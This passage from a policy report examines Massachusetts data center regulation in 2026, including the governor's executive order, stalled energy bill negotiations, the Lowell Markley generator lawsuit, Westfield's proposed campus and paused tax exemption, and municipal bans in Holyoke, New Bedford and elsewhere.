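| Howard's economic development amendment | 20 MW or more | State and local permits, and the exemption | Rejected |
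| Moore's moratorium | 20 MW or more | All state and local approvals until November 2027 | Rejected once, then withdrawn |

### The talks on a final bill

Since July, a committee of three senators and three representatives has been trying to combine the House and Senate energy bills. Barrett leads the Senate side. On July 31 Healey wrote to the negotiators, urging them to protect ratepayers, communities and the environment from data centers in line with the Framework (Massachusetts governor's office, *Governor Healey Lays Out Energy Affordability Priorities*, 2026). She signed the order less than six weeks later, while the talks continued.

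The Union of Concerned Scientists also asked the legislature in August for stronger data center protections than the bills contained. But data centers are a small part of the negotiation. The Senate bill also covers gas pipe replacement, solar permits, energy efficiency programs and companies that sell electricity door to door, and Barrett estimates it would save more than $14 billion over ten years. A dispute over any of the larger items could keep the data center provision from passing too.

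Wolman (2026) reported in *‘We’re at a sensitive moment’* that by late November the negotiators were warning that the talks could fail. On December 3 García called the situation a stalemate. If the House and Senate have not approved a final text by the end of the session on January 5, 2027, both versions die and supporters will have to file new bills.

Missing the deadline would not necessarily end the effort. In January 2021 lawmakers passed a major climate bill just before their session ended, and Baker vetoed it when they no longer had time to override him. They filed it again, and he signed an amended version that March.

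A new data center bill could be short. One sentence could authorize MassDEP and the EFSB to require a community benefits agreement, which would answer the developer's main argument about statutory authority. Another could specify whether the city or town has to sign the agreement. The negotiators could try to add both sentences to the energy bill now, but they have only a month left, and the Senate turned down a permit rule in July.

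## Lowell: a data center built before the order

Howard represents Lowell, the city whose data center did the most to start the Massachusetts debate. The Markley Group, a Boston company, has run the center in the middle of a neighborhood since 2015. The order does not apply to the existing center, and it might not have covered the expansion that led neighbors to sue.

### From a pasta factory to 27 generators

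Markley's 14 acres lie between Sacred Heart and Back Central, two dense neighborhoods that the state designates as environmental justice communities because of their large minority populations. The site was industrial before the houses were built. A bleachery for Lowell's textile mills opened there in 1833, and the Prince Spaghetti Company built a factory in 1939, according to *Lowell Politics* (2026), a local newsletter. Prince's closure in 1997 eliminated more than 400 jobs. The factory's buildings were strong enough to hold tons of flour and water, which later made them well suited to a data center.

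The main building has 352,000 square feet. It stores data for hundreds of customers, including hospitals, universities and police stations, according to CBS News' *A rare look inside the largest data center in Massachusetts*. Markley argues that this makes it a different kind of business from the hyperscale centers that serve AI companies.

The easiest way to track the center's growth is through its backup generators, because MassDEP has to approve them. The totals below come from the Conservation Law Foundation's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief and Petition for Review* (2026), which the foundation, a Yale Law School clinic, and a private law firm filed for ten residents.

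| Date | Generators allowed | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First installation | 7 | Standard state rules, with no separate air plan |
| November 2023 | 11 | Includes four new 3 MW generators |
| March 2025 | 19 | Up to 100 hours a year each |
| July 2025 | 27 | Includes eight new 3 MW generators; up to 70 hours a year each |

Markley asked for the lower limit of 70 hours to keep its potential emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, below 50 tons a year. Above that level it would have faced a stricter review. The July 2025 plan allows 42.92 tons. At 100 hours each, the same 27 generators could have emitted about 61 tons, so agreeing to run each one less let Markley add generators without the stricter review.

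### Noise, exhaust and electric bills

Noise is the complaint that has been measured the most. One resident recorded sound levels for a year, and the residents say the readings regularly exceeded state limits. A noise expert vouched for the data, but MassDEP's hearing officer ruled that neither the resident nor the expert was competent to testify. No neutral body has confirmed the readings. Other accounts rely on personal testimony, such as that of Jake Fortes, who lives in his childhood home beside the center and told WBUR that the cooling system sounds like an idling jet.

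Markley says its generators run only for a five-minute test each week and produce about 44 decibels, "quieter than a soft conversation three feet away", according to *Noise, fumes, dust, and water mist* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP carried by RTL Today. A CBS News crew could barely hear the generators over the birds. Fortes had predicted an hour earlier that the company would quiet its equipment for the visit, and Markley couldn't say how hard the engines were working.

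The company's figure doesn't resolve the complaint about the cooling equipment, which runs all the time, or establish whether the generators are too loud. Massachusetts generally limits noise to 10 decibels above the background, so a 44-decibel generator could be lawful on a busy afternoon but break the limit on a night when the background is 33 decibels.

The evidence on exhaust is mostly testimony. Fortes says fumes flow toward his bedroom windows. One plaintiff with asthma says she has needed her inhaler daily since the 2025 expansion, up from about once every five months. The Conservation Law Foundation also cites federal screening data that put the area in the 97th percentile nationally for nitrogen oxide emissions. That figure shows the neighborhood already had a pollution problem, but not how much of the pollution comes from Markley, because traffic emits the same gases.

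Testing for five minutes a week comes to about four hours a year, far less than the 70 hours the permit allows. The residents allege that Markley runs the generators outside its approved schedule and that its logs omit four of the generators. If the company is right about its testing, complete logs of when the generators ran could easily prove it.

Neighbors also worry about mist from the cooling towers, which can spread Legionnaires' disease if bacteria grow in the water. One plaintiff has stopped letting her grandchildren use her pool because of this risk, though her fear isn't based on an outbreak. Markley told AFP that it tests its water for the disease twice a year. Markley has better evidence on how much water it uses. It reports 60,000 to 120,000 gallons a day, which matched some of the water bills that CBS News obtained. Some large data centers use up to 5 million gallons a day.

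The claim about electric bills is the weakest. Howard's figure of increases above 50 percent comes from residents' accounts. CommonWealth Beacon reported that National Grid, the local utility, upgraded 199 poles to bring the center more power. But utilities generally spread such costs over a wide territory, so a family next door to the center would normally pay the same rates as a family several towns away.

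### Taxes and jobs

Lowell's $77 million tax break is worth about $3.9 million a year to Markley. Over 20 years the company should pay the city about $12 million in net taxes, according to CommonWealth Beacon, or about $600,000 a year. The deal looks poor for the city if Markley would have come anyway, but the city is probably ahead if the site would otherwise have stayed empty.

Sources differ on how many people work at the Lowell data center. CommonWealth Beacon put the workforce at about 100, while a staff member in a company video said 50. A representative of the electricians' union told CBS News that about a dozen of its members were working there in a slow period, along with a dozen pipe fitters, and that a big project can employ 80 to 100. These union jobs help explain why union members opposed limits on expansion.

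According to the residents' complaint, Markley promised to fill at least 25 percent of its workforce through local hiring in return for the tax break. The company's April 2025 filing listed seven employees who lived in Lowell. That is 14 percent of 50 workers or 7 percent of 100. Markley might have kept its promise if "local" includes nearby towns, so a community benefits agreement would need to define the word.

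A contractor who lives a few streets away told AFP he was grateful to Markley for redeveloping a site that he said had been rife with drug use. Markley says it has planted 2,000 trees. The whole city shares the tax revenue and many residents like the cleaner site, but the people who live along its fence get most of the noise and exhaust.

### The moratorium

By early 2026 Markley was buying more property nearby and had asked to store roughly 100,000 more gallons of diesel, a request it later withdrew. On March 10 the city council voted 10–0 to halt new data centers and expansions of existing ones throughout Lowell. One councilor abstained because he is treasurer of a youth football league that receives money from Markley.

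The moratorium lasts 360 days, and the council can extend it once, by up to 180 days, with a two-thirds vote, according to *Massachusetts Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of local restrictions. Counted from the vote to adopt it, the moratorium would end around March 5, 2027, or around September 1 with the full extension. City staff are supposed to use the time to study data centers' effects and draft new zoning. They must also consider whether to require a community benefits agreement.

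*Lowell Politics* attributes the lopsided vote to the moratorium's fixed end date and to councilors' belief that a limit on expansion would not threaten existing jobs. Some councilors still found the choice hard. Rita Mercier, torn between the neighbors and the union, asked, "Which one of my children do I like the best?"

Markley sued over the moratorium, then reached an agreement with the city that lets it go ahead with expansion plans that predate it, GBH reported. At a forum in June, a city planner told residents that the existing center is grandfathered, so it can keep operating even if new zoning would forbid it, according to InsideLowell's *Data Center Public Forum*.

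### The lawsuit over the air permit

The residents sued on April 27, 2026, to challenge MassDEP's approval of the 27-generator plan. They argue that MassDEP should have required a cumulative impact analysis and MEPA review, considered alternatives to diesel, and properly addressed noise and the cooling towers. They also say the agency relied on false information. Markley's application in spring 2025 reported seven generators on the site, but residents' drone footage from June showed 21. A MassDEP engineer counted 22 that September, though the approval then in effect allowed 19.

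Much of the case concerns the residents' right to be heard. They first appealed within MassDEP, where a hearing officer recommended dismissing the appeal. He found that all but one of them lacked standing, the right to bring a challenge, because they had not submitted individual sworn statements about how the center affected them. The commissioner adopted his recommendation in March 2026. In July she refused to reconsider, writing that the residents had shown no clear error, according to InsideLowell's *Court Rules Against Markley and DEP on Backup Generators*.

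While the appeal was pending, MassDEP signed a consent order that let Markley install and run the eight generators at issue. The residents learned of the order about four months later, after they noticed construction and asked the company about it. MassDEP said it commonly uses such orders to keep a facility operating until a permit becomes final. The commissioner called this one an "interim exercise of MassDEP's enforcement discretion". Even if the practice is lawful, it greatly weakens an appeal, because the equipment can be running before the appeal is decided.

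On August 10, Judge C. William Barrett stopped Markley from installing four of the eight generators while the lawsuit continues. The residents had asked him to block all eight, but he let the company keep running the four already installed, under the permit's conditions. InsideLowell reported that he found the possible harm to residents would "far outweigh any harm to Markley", partly because the company was not using all the generators it had. Markley's chief executive said the ruling was based on limited facts and that the company would win once the court saw the full record.

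The ruling left Markley with permission to run 23 generators. As far as public reporting shows, the court had not decided the case by early December. Construction was still under way when AFP visited in October. If the residents win, the court could set aside the approval of the eight generators and send the case back to MassDEP for a full hearing, but the rest of the center would stay open. Markley also faces a separate class action over noise.

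### Whether the order would have covered Markley

Markley's electrical load in Lowell is not public, and the company would not disclose it to CBS News. CBS reported up to 30 MW for Markley's Boston center, and Baxtel lists 40 MW for the two sites together, which leaves 10 MW for Lowell. InsideLowell gives 40 to 50 MW for Lowell alone, without a source. Power Technology lists 50 MW but places Lowell in England, so its figure deserves little weight.

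The data center's true load is probably above 10 MW. Twenty-three generators would be a lot for a 10 MW load, even with spares, and eight of them supply 3 MW each. But some of the generators are there only in case others fail, so their total capacity doesn't show whether the load exceeds 25 MW.

The order appears to count only the power that an expansion adds, so the data center's current load probably doesn't matter. The July 2025 plan included eight new 3 MW generators, or 24 MW of backup. If those generators were meant to cover all the new demand, with some held in reserve, the new demand would be less than 24 MW, and the order would not have applied even if Healey had signed it two years earlier. This is only an estimate, because a data center can add demand without adding backup.

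The earlier stages may have been too small as well. If the seven original generators were 3 MW each, they would supply 21 MW, though their size is not clear from the complaint. The 2023 approval added 12 MW of backup. A center could therefore grow in stages from 7 generators to 27 without needing a community benefits agreement.

Residents would have a good argument for combining the last two stages, because Markley applied for the final eight generators in April 2025, weeks after MassDEP approved a total of 19. The order would be easier to apply if MassDEP wrote a rule that counted everything a company adds over, say, five years.

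Markley's next expansion could be large enough for the order to apply. In December 2025 a company controlled by Markley's chief executive bought a closed power plant on Tanner Street, a third of a mile from the data center, according to the Conservation Law Foundation's complaint. The plant's old turbine could generate 85 MW. No public plan gives the power demand of a future data center, but one that used even a third of the turbine's output would draw about 28 MW, enough to fall under the order whether the state treated it as a new center or an expansion.

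Markley would then need a community benefits agreement before MassDEP could approve the generators. The order might also prevent another consent order like the one in 2025, because it bars state agencies from issuing any "authorization", not just a final permit, for a covered project that has not met the order's conditions. A 20 MW center on Tanner Street would face none of these requirements, though the city's own rules might still stop it.

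### The case for a remedy in Lowell

The Conservation Law Foundation supports the order but argues that protecting future neighbors is only half of environmental justice. Its attorney Adam Reynolds said that if such safeguards had existed earlier, Lowell "could have had a very different experience". The Framework's standards on noise and air, or early talks with residents, may have made that difference, but the order's 25 MW threshold might have excluded Markley.

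When reporters asked Healey how the order might have changed the Lowell project, she declined to speculate, The New Bedford Light reported. She said that community support was important and that the order gives communities a voice. But it gives Markley's current neighbors, who still live beside the generators, no right to reopen an old permit or demand an agreement from a center that isn't expanding.

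A fair argument for leaving existing centers out is that Markley invested under the rules in force at the time, and companies that expect the state to change old permits will be more reluctant to build. Existing centers must still comply with their permits, however, and MassDEP has not always enforced its rules firmly. According to the residents' complaint, Markley failed to file an emissions report for 2017, and the agency fined it $500 in 2023.

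In its statement, the Conservation Law Foundation calls for "action to correct the impacts of past decisions" without specifying what the state should do. Complete generator logs and independent sound measurements would be a sensible start because they would settle several of the disputes above. Section 8 of the order, which covers yearly disclosures by operating data centers, might help if the state applies it to Markley, but guidance alone may not compel the company to report.

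Lowell can also act without the governor. Massachusetts boards of health have power over nuisances, and a company with a grandfathered zoning use must still follow health rules. The city also has some bargaining power because Markley wants to expand. The city could permit a new building in return for quieter cooling equipment or fewer diesel generators at the old one, but it weakened its bargaining position when it agreed to let Markley's earlier plans proceed.

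Honest Future for Lowell, the group Fortes founded, wants new zoning that would require a public hearing and a special permit for any increase in a data center's power load or fuel storage. The rule would have no 25 MW threshold, so it could cover gradual growth that the order misses. It would also make minor upgrades slow and expensive, and the city might do better to exempt small changes but count repeated ones together.

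## Westfield: a proposed $4 billion campus and a suspended tax exemption

In 2021, Westfield, a city of about 41,000 people in western Massachusetts, approved a data center project much larger than Lowell's. Westfield turned against the project before construction began, whereas Lowell's data center was already running when that city decided to limit it. The Westfield project helped bring about the state's tax exemption for data centers, which Healey has since suspended.

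### Ten buildings beside an airport

The developer, Servistar Realties, has three equal partners from Connecticut's energy industry: Erik Bartone, Paul Corey and John Fonfara, who is also a Connecticut state senator. In 2021 they proposed a campus of ten data centers next to Westfield's airport, for tenants such as Amazon or Microsoft. The Westfield Planning Board (2021) put the site at about 162 acres in 16 parcels and the buildings at more than 2.7 million square feet. Servistar would leave about a third of the land undisturbed to protect wetlands and drinking water.

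Two high-voltage power lines cross the site, which is much of its appeal. According to *Ban! Ban! Ban!* (2026), an article from the western Massachusetts news site The Shoestring, each building would hold 18 to 42 MW of computing equipment. Ten buildings would need 180 to 420 MW, plus power for cooling. Westfield's total electricity demand peaks at 85 MW. The examples below assume a 300 MW campus.

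Bartone told the Planning Board in October 2021 that each building would have 13 diesel generators, The Westfield News reported. That makes 130 for the campus, compared with 27 in Markley's disputed permit. With 6,500 to 13,000 gallons of fuel under each generator, the site, which is near an aquifer, could store 845,000 to 1.7 million gallons of diesel.

Bartone estimated that each building would use an average of only 400 gallons of water, presumably per day, which is surprisingly low. At that rate, the campus would use 4,000 gallons a day, while Markley reports at least 60,000 for a much smaller center. A cooling system that recycles its water could explain part of the difference, but the city would be wise to ask for a new estimate.

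Servistar planned to build in phases, starting with a high-voltage utility yard, and expected to break ground in fall 2023. The special permit it received in 2021 covers only the first phase.

### Jobs and payments to the city

The Planning Board's 2021 report projected more than 400 permanent jobs, plus about 1,800 construction jobs per building. But in 2025, Jeff Daley, who runs the quasi-public Westmass Area Development Corporation, told GBH he projected 1,800 to 2,000 construction jobs in total over eight to ten years. He also projected 400 permanent jobs with average salaries above $100,000, and an investment of $2.5 billion to $4 billion.

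The two construction figures are compatible if the same crews move from one building to the next. Neither projection is independent, because the board relied on Servistar's application and testimony, and Westmass consulted on the project. The permanent jobs are especially uncertain, since Servistar has not announced a tenant and the tenant would do most of the hiring.

In October 2021, Westfield's City Council conditionally approved a deal under which Servistar would pay $352 million over 40 years, an average of $8.8 million a year, instead of ordinary property taxes. The Shoestring's *AI Hallucination?* (2025), an investigation of the project, described these payments as a small fraction of the normal tax bill. The deal also exempts computer hardware from the city's personal property tax and sets no deadline for construction.

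Dave Flaherty, one of three councilors who voted no, told The Shoestring that the developers had presented the deal as "take it or leave it". Some councilors suspected that Servistar was using Westfield to get better terms elsewhere. State officials had told Flaherty that the council was free to negotiate, but he thought cities like Westfield lacked the expertise or the nerve.

### The sales tax exemption

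Servistar also wanted relief from the state's 6.25 percent sales and use tax. In 2022, Kelly Pease, Westfield's state representative, began filing bills for an exemption. Servistar and Westmass were the only groups that reported lobbying on the measure that year, and Servistar spent $180,000 on lobbying from 2022 to 2024. The exemption passed as part of the 2024 economic development law, with support from Pease, Representative Michael Finn and Senator John Velis.

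The Westfield campus would easily meet the exemption's minimums of 100,000 square feet and $50 million in investment. The state can also ask applicants for their expected peak demand and written confirmation from the utility that the grid can handle it. Certification lasts 20 years.

A tenant that buys $1 billion of servers and other equipment would save:

$1 billion × 6.25% = $62.5 million

Daley told GBH that data centers replace their equipment every three to five years. If the tenant spent another $1 billion every four years, it would make five purchases during the 20-year term and save $312.5 million, or about $15.6 million a year. That is about $39,000 a year for each of 400 permanent jobs, or about $156,000 at the legal minimum of 100 jobs.

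If the campus would be built without the exemption, the state loses that money and the tenants keep it. Daley has said data center companies "won't even look at Massachusetts" without one, which would mean the state is giving up tax it would never have collected.

The price of power probably matters more to the decision. A 300 MW campus running at 80 percent of its maximum would use about 2.1 million megawatt-hours a year. Paying three-quarters of a cent more per kilowatt-hour than at a rival site would cancel the $15.6 million saving on equipment. Adam Winstanley, a commercial developer who considered another Westfield site in 2024 but gave up on the idea, told The Shoestring that data center operators typically want power at 5 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while New England's average is around 24. A campus that bought power wholesale would pay less than the average, and the exemption covers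 electricity too, but neither the lower price nor the exemption would solve the shortage of grid capacity that Winstanley also described.

Finn defended the exemption as a way to bring work to a district that had lost jobs at Smith & Wesson, Lego and MassMutual. Thirty-two states subsidize data centers. GBH cited a study by Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, which found that at least ten states were losing more than $100 million a year in tax revenue from data centers. But three years after Connecticut passed an exemption, only the insurer Cigna had used it.

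Flaherty, who ran an information technology business, objected that a company with its own small data center would pay full tax on the same device that a hyperscale competitor bought tax-free. At the state's hearing on the rules in August 2025, environmental advocates wanted conditions on efficiency, pollution, and energy and water use. The rules called for some information about clean energy but did not make clean energy a condition of the tax break.

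### Healey's pause

Healey stopped accepting applications for the tax exemption on June 25, 2026, about a month after it opened. The state said the pause would last until stronger protections were in place but gave no date. According to GBH, nobody had applied yet.

At the September signing, Healey said she had signed the 2024 law but had not put the exemption in it, Boston 25 News reported. She said she no longer thought the tax break was right, given communities' concerns. Her account of where the exemption came from is fair, but it leaves out part of her role. She could have returned the bill to the legislature with an amendment, although doing so over one clause would have delayed a large package. Her administration also wrote the exemption's rules and opened it to applicants.

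The exemption is still in the law, so a developer that qualifies for it could ask a court whether the administration may refuse applications indefinitely. The pause has stayed in effect so far because nobody has challenged it.

### From support to a moratorium

In 2021 local officials mostly saw the campus as a source of tax revenue, and Daley told BusinessWest (2021) that it could be a "game changer" for the region. By 2026 the city's boards were voting firmly against it.

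| Date | Body | Decision | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2021 | Planning Board | Recommend the project for the tax deal | 6–1 |
| October 2021 | Planning Board | Grant the special permit and approve the site plan | Unanimous |
| October 2021 | City Council | Approve the 40-year tax deal | Passed, with three opposed |
| June 18, 2026 | City Council | Adopt a one-year moratorium, first vote | Unanimous |
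| July 6, 2026 | City Council | Adopt the moratorium, final vote | Unanimous |
| October 2026 | Planning Board | Refuse to extend the special permit | Unanimous |

Donna Lisi, a resident, said at the July meeting that she didn't think the room had been this full in 2021, according to WAMC's *Pioneer Valley communities continue to rally against data centers* (2026). About 100 residents filled the June hearing, and most raised their hands to support the moratorium. BusinessWest, which is generally pro-development, also supported a pause.

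City Councilor Kristen Mello, who had voted against the project in 2021, made the main case for the moratorium. She argued that Westfield sits in a bowl of mountains that traps polluted air. Its residents already have high rates of asthma and high levels of PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals that contaminated the local water. She wanted a year for scientists to advise the city on whether any site was safe (The Reminder, *Westfield council supports moratorium to halt new data centers*, 2026). Others worried about water, electric bills and secrecy. One resident asked the council to ban non-disclosure agreements, which the state order later banned only for state agencies (The Reminder, *Westfield City Council approves data center moratorium*, 2026).

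On the other side, the electricians' union said the campus would bring construction work and tax revenue. A resident from the south of the city asked whether people on the north side, where the site is, would repay the revenue lost because of projects they had blocked. Support was stronger than the council votes suggest. *As Westfield data center permit vote looms* (Paleologopoulos, 2026) describes a September rally at which about a hundred tradesmen outnumbered the opponents. The turnout is weak evidence of opinion across the city, because a union can organize its members to attend, but it does show that the community was divided.

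Servistar wanted assurance that the campus could go ahead. It told the mayor's office that it would not connect directly to the local distribution system and so would have "no negative impact" on other customers' electricity costs. A separate substation, paid for by the developer, would protect those customers from most local grid costs, but it would not stop a 300 MW load from raising wholesale prices across New England.

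### The Planning Board refuses an extension

The moratorium didn't apply to Servistar at first. City Planner Jay Vinskey said it would not affect the 2021 special permit while that permit was valid. But the special permit would lapse on October 19, 2026, unless Servistar obtained a building permit by then or showed "good cause" for more time.

The Planning Board unanimously denied Servistar's request for a three-year extension of its special permit, citing a lack of good cause (Porter, 2026, *Westfield Planning Board denies special permit extension for Servistar data center*). Bishop (2026), in *Westfield Planning Board denies permit extension for hyperscale data center project*, wrote that the campus had no path forward without the extension. On November 4, Servistar sued the board's members in the state's Land Court to appeal the denial (Porter, 2026, *Servistar files Land Court appeal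 of denial of permit extension*). As far as public reporting shows, the court had not ruled by early December.

Massachusetts judges generally uphold a local board's permit decision unless it rests on a legal mistake or is unreasonable. Servistar could argue that it needed the tax exemption to attract a tenant, and that the state opened the program only in May 2026 and closed it a month later.

The city has a lot of evidence on its side. When it mailed the special permit to Servistar in 2021, the envelope came back marked "refused", although the partners later received a copy by email. The company withdrew from a study of its grid connection in February 2022. At the end of 2024 the state dissolved the company for failing to file annual reports, which Bartone has called a minor technicality. Fonfara said in March 2025 that he had left and that the project had been dead for two years for lack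 of financing. The missing tax exemption might explain why Servistar had no tenant, but not why it did so little of the preparation.

### What the campus would need under the order

Servistar had not sought any state permits when Healey signed the order, so it has no earlier approval to rely on. The campus is far above the 25 MW threshold. Servistar could hardly avoid the threshold by counting each building separately, because it has presented all ten as one project since 2021.

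If the company revived the project, a sensible sequence would be:

1. **Restore the local permit.** Servistar would have to win in court or apply again after the moratorium. A new application would also have to meet whatever zoning the city had adopted by then.
2. **Restart the grid study.** The general manager of Westfield Gas and Electric, the city-owned utility, expects the study and a new substation to take about five years. The other steps could proceed in the meantime.
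3. **Begin environmental review.** Servistar never made the MEPA filing it had planned for January 2022, and by June 2026 it had not sought wetlands permits either.
4. **Negotiate a community benefits agreement.** The best time would be after residents had seen the environmental study.
5. **Apply for state permits.** MassDEP would review the generators and the project's conformance with the Framework. The EFSB might also have a role, because the 2021 plans included natural gas generators as well as diesel.

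The fourth step would reopen the bargaining that Flaherty thought the city had handled badly. The 2021 tax deal is unlikely to count as a community benefits agreement, because the council approved it years before the order and without the public engagement OEJE now expects. Residents could ask for larger payments or fewer diesel generators.

Servistar might look for friendlier partners than the City Council, such as the electricians' union and local businesses. OEJE would then have to decide whether their signatures were enough.

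State and city policies could also conflict on the design. The Framework encourages developers to replace diesel generators with solar power and batteries. But Westfield had a separate moratorium on battery storage in June, and Mello said a data center application at that time could not include batteries.

The clean energy rule could cost more than the tax exemption would save. A 300 MW campus that bought no new clean power would owe about $74 million a year at the suppliers' rate of $35 per megawatt-hour, though MassDEP may not adopt that rate for data centers. This is more than eight times the average yearly payment to Westfield in the 2021 deal.

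### Separating the causes

Four government decisions now stand in the project's way, and each affects it differently.

| Decision | Effect on the campus | What could remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal to extend the permit | Ends the 2021 local approval | A ruling by the Land Court |
| City moratorium | Blocks a new local application | Expiration in July 2027, unless the city extends it |
| Tax exemption pause | Adds $62.5 million of tax per $1 billion of equipment | A state decision to reopen applications |
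| Executive order | Blocks state permits until the developer meets the conditions | An agreement and a project that meets the Framework |

The immediate legal obstacles are the city's refusal and its moratorium. The moratorium covered the first phase only because of the refusal, and it kept Servistar from applying for a new permit the day after the refusal. The city took both actions under zoning powers it had before Healey signed the order.

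The tax pause doesn't prohibit construction, but it could end the project if Daley is right about what tenants require. The order has had no direct effect so far, because Servistar never got far enough to apply for state permits. The order may have discouraged investors, although the company had trouble with financing years earlier.

The order would matter most if Servistar won in court. The first phase could then escape the moratorium, and the city would have much less power to stop it through zoning. The requirement for a community benefits agreement would become the main source of local bargaining power. Servistar would also be short of time. A three-year extension would give it until October 2029 to obtain a building permit, but the utility could not finish the grid connection until about two years after that, even if work began now.

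## Holyoke and New Bedford: cities that turned to bans

On June 16, 2026, two days before Westfield's council first voted for its moratorium, neighboring Holyoke became the first city in Massachusetts to ban new data centers. The ban also ended a plan for a center too small for the order to cover. New Bedford's council approved a ban in November, although nobody was known to have proposed a data center there.

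### A data center in a paper mill

Chestnut River Power and Infrastructure, a Boston developer, wanted to put a 20 MW data center in the vacant Hampden Papers mill on Water Street, near Holyoke's canals. The project would have cost $200 million and paid about $2 million a year in property tax, according to Athol Daily News' *Holyoke first in state to ban development of AI data centers* (2026). The company had not bought the mill or applied for permits.

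Holyoke's main attraction was its power supply. The city owns its utility, Holyoke Gas & Electric, which runs a hydroelectric plant. Benjamin Marshall, Chestnut River's co-managing director, said a substation near the mill had 25 MW of unused capacity. He promised that the center would pay the full cost of its power and would not affect residents' bills.

Despite the offer of clean hydropower, the utility has no surplus from its hydroelectric plant, The Shoestring reported, and the city's demand peaks at about 75 MW. The center could have raised that peak by more than a quarter, so the utility would have needed to buy more power from elsewhere.

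The company's water figures also conflicted. Athol Daily News reported a preliminary estimate of 250,000 gallons a day, at least twice what Markley reports in Lowell. But Marshall said, according to WAMC's *Holyoke councilors mull data center ban as developer seeks former complex*, that the center would use "little to no municipal water" because its cooling system would recirculate water. The larger figure may have been for an earlier design. A permit application would have helped settle the question, but the council voted before the company filed one.

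Mayor Joshua Garcia defended the project in early June as "fundamentally different" from the giant campuses in the news. He compared it to the Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center, a nonprofit research center in Holyoke that several universities have used since 2012. Unlike that center, Chestnut River's project would have paid property tax.

### The choice between a pause and a ban

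The ban originated before the public anger about the mill. A proposal to restrict data centers reached the council on January 20 and had public hearings in February and April. Residents learned about Chestnut River only in late spring, although records obtained by The Shoestring show that the company had been in touch with the city's utility since December. Marshall later said the company "didn't get enough chance" to explain how its project differed from larger ones. Approaching residents in the winter might have given it more time to do so.

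Once the plan was public, at least 100 people rallied outside City Hall. Councilors then had two options:

- **A two-year moratorium.** Council President Tessa Murphy-Romboletti objected to permanently banning any industry without a deadline or a commitment to write better rules. The city's law department also thought a temporary halt would be easier to defend.
- **A ban.** Councilor Anne Thalheimer, its sponsor, said residents wanted full protection. Councilor Israel Rivera argued that the neighborhoods near the mill already had enough industry and high rates of asthma.

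The moratorium failed 3–2 in committee, and the full council passed the ban 9–4. Nine votes was the minimum needed, because the state's Zoning Act requires two-thirds of Holyoke's 13-member council to approve a zoning change like this.

Garcia signed the ban a few days later and said he appreciated "seeing democracy work". Marshall said in NEPM's *Holyoke bans future data centers as Westfield mulls a moratorium* (2026) that Chestnut River had decided not to fight it and would instead look at other former manufacturing cities with vacant buildings and suitable zoning.

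### What the Holyoke ordinance prohibits

Holyoke's zoning had classified data storage as warehousing, so data centers could go wherever warehouses could. The council removed the reference to data from the definition of a warehouse, made data centers a separate use, and banned that use in every zoning district, according to The Reminder's *Holyoke bans future data center developments* (2026).

The measure bans new data centers of any size. The existing research center may keep operating as a permitted use up to 12 MW, a limit that several news reports misread as the threshold for the ban.

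The ordinance doesn't mention a second computing site in Holyoke, a supercomputer that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory keeps in two steel pods near the river. The mayor's office didn't know the site existed until The Shoestring pointed it out. The Zoning Act generally lets a lawful use continue after the rules change, so the supercomputer can probably stay, but expanding it could be harder.

Holyoke was the first city to ban data centers, but Shutesbury, a small town nearby, had already prohibited them in all its zoning districts in September 2025.

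### A project too small for the order

Healey signed the order twelve weeks after Holyoke's vote. The mill project was below the order's 25 MW threshold, so Chestnut River would not have needed a community benefits agreement even if the order had been in force earlier. If the old zoning allowed warehouses by right at the site, the city could not easily have refused the building either.

The substation would probably have kept the center below the threshold anyway, because it had only 25 MW of spare capacity and the order applies only to projects that exceed 25 MW. The threshold makes sense for separating large projects from small ones across the state, but a project outside the order can still be very large for one city. In Holyoke, such a project could increase peak demand by a third.

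The permit rule that the Senate rejected in July had a lower threshold of 20 MW, which would have just covered the project. Since neither rule was in force, only its own zoning protected Holyoke.

### New Bedford's ban

New Bedford acted before it had a project to oppose. In September 2026, Mayor Jon Mitchell proposed a ban to immediately close the gap left by the city's by-right zoning and give the Planning Department time to write an approval process that addressed risks to infrastructure and quality of life.

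The city may not have needed a ban. Derek Santos, its economic development director, had said in July that it lacked parcels large enough for a data center, though he thought a project might become possible later as the technology changed.

Santos was right about large campuses, but the Holyoke plan shows that a smaller center can fit in an old mill. New Bedford, a former textile city with many mill buildings, resembles the places Marshall said his company would look next. A 20 MW project there would also have been too small for the order to cover. The by-right zoning was therefore a real gap, even if a proposal was unlikely.

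The measure advanced in late October. Ferguson (2026), in *New Bedford advances measure to ban data centers*, described it as an indefinite ban meant to give planners time for research. The council then approved it, according to The Providence Focal's *New Bedford City Council Bans Data Centers, Citing Power and Water Strains* (2026), which reported on November 14 that the start date and any exemptions were unclear. Under the Zoning Act, a zoning change generally takes effect on the date of the council's vote.

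The start date could matter because, under the same law, an owner who files a subdivision plan before a zoning change takes effect can often keep the old rules for that land for eight years. A city that announces a ban months in advance gives developers time to file such a plan.

### Rules in other communities

Everett, just north of Boston, moved toward strict limits. Residents worried that a data center might be built on a former ExxonMobil site. The developer, the Davis Companies, had no specific plans for one but wanted to keep the option. A planning board member proposed a citywide ban, but on June 8 the city council instead gave initial approval to limits of 5 MW and 20,000 square feet, Zolot reported in *City Council Advances Strict Limits on Data Centers in Zoning Overhaul*. The council expected to take its final vote two weeks later. "It's not a ban," Councilor Katy Rogers said,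 but she called the rules "extremely strict".

Northampton started to consider rules for data centers when its Coca-Cola plant was about to close and residents feared that a data center would replace it (Cammalleri, 2026, *As Coca-Cola plant closes, Northampton weighs rules for AI data centers*). On November 5, after debating whether to include limits on electricity use, the City Council unanimously adopted a yearlong moratorium (Cammalleri, 2026, *Northampton City Council unanimously approves yearlong moratorium on AI data centers*). A committee is studying how data centers affect the places that host them. In neighboring Easthampton, the Planning Board unanimously backed a draft moratorium in September (Ferland, 2026, *Easthampton moves to pause data centers*), and the city had adopted one by early November.

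Other communities have used a range of approaches:

- **Mansfield** voted at its May town meeting to consider only centers of 2 MW or less (Hoodline's *Mansfield Pulls Plug On Mega Data Centers*, 2026).
- **Southborough** requires a special permit and has adopted setbacks of 1,000 feet from neighboring land zoned for homes or conservation.
- **Greenfield** unanimously adopted a one-year moratorium in September (Schofield, 2026, *Greenfield City Council adopts one-year moratorium on data centers*).
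- **Taunton**'s council voted for both a ban and a moratorium (WSAR's *Taunton councilors ban data centers, approve moratorium*).

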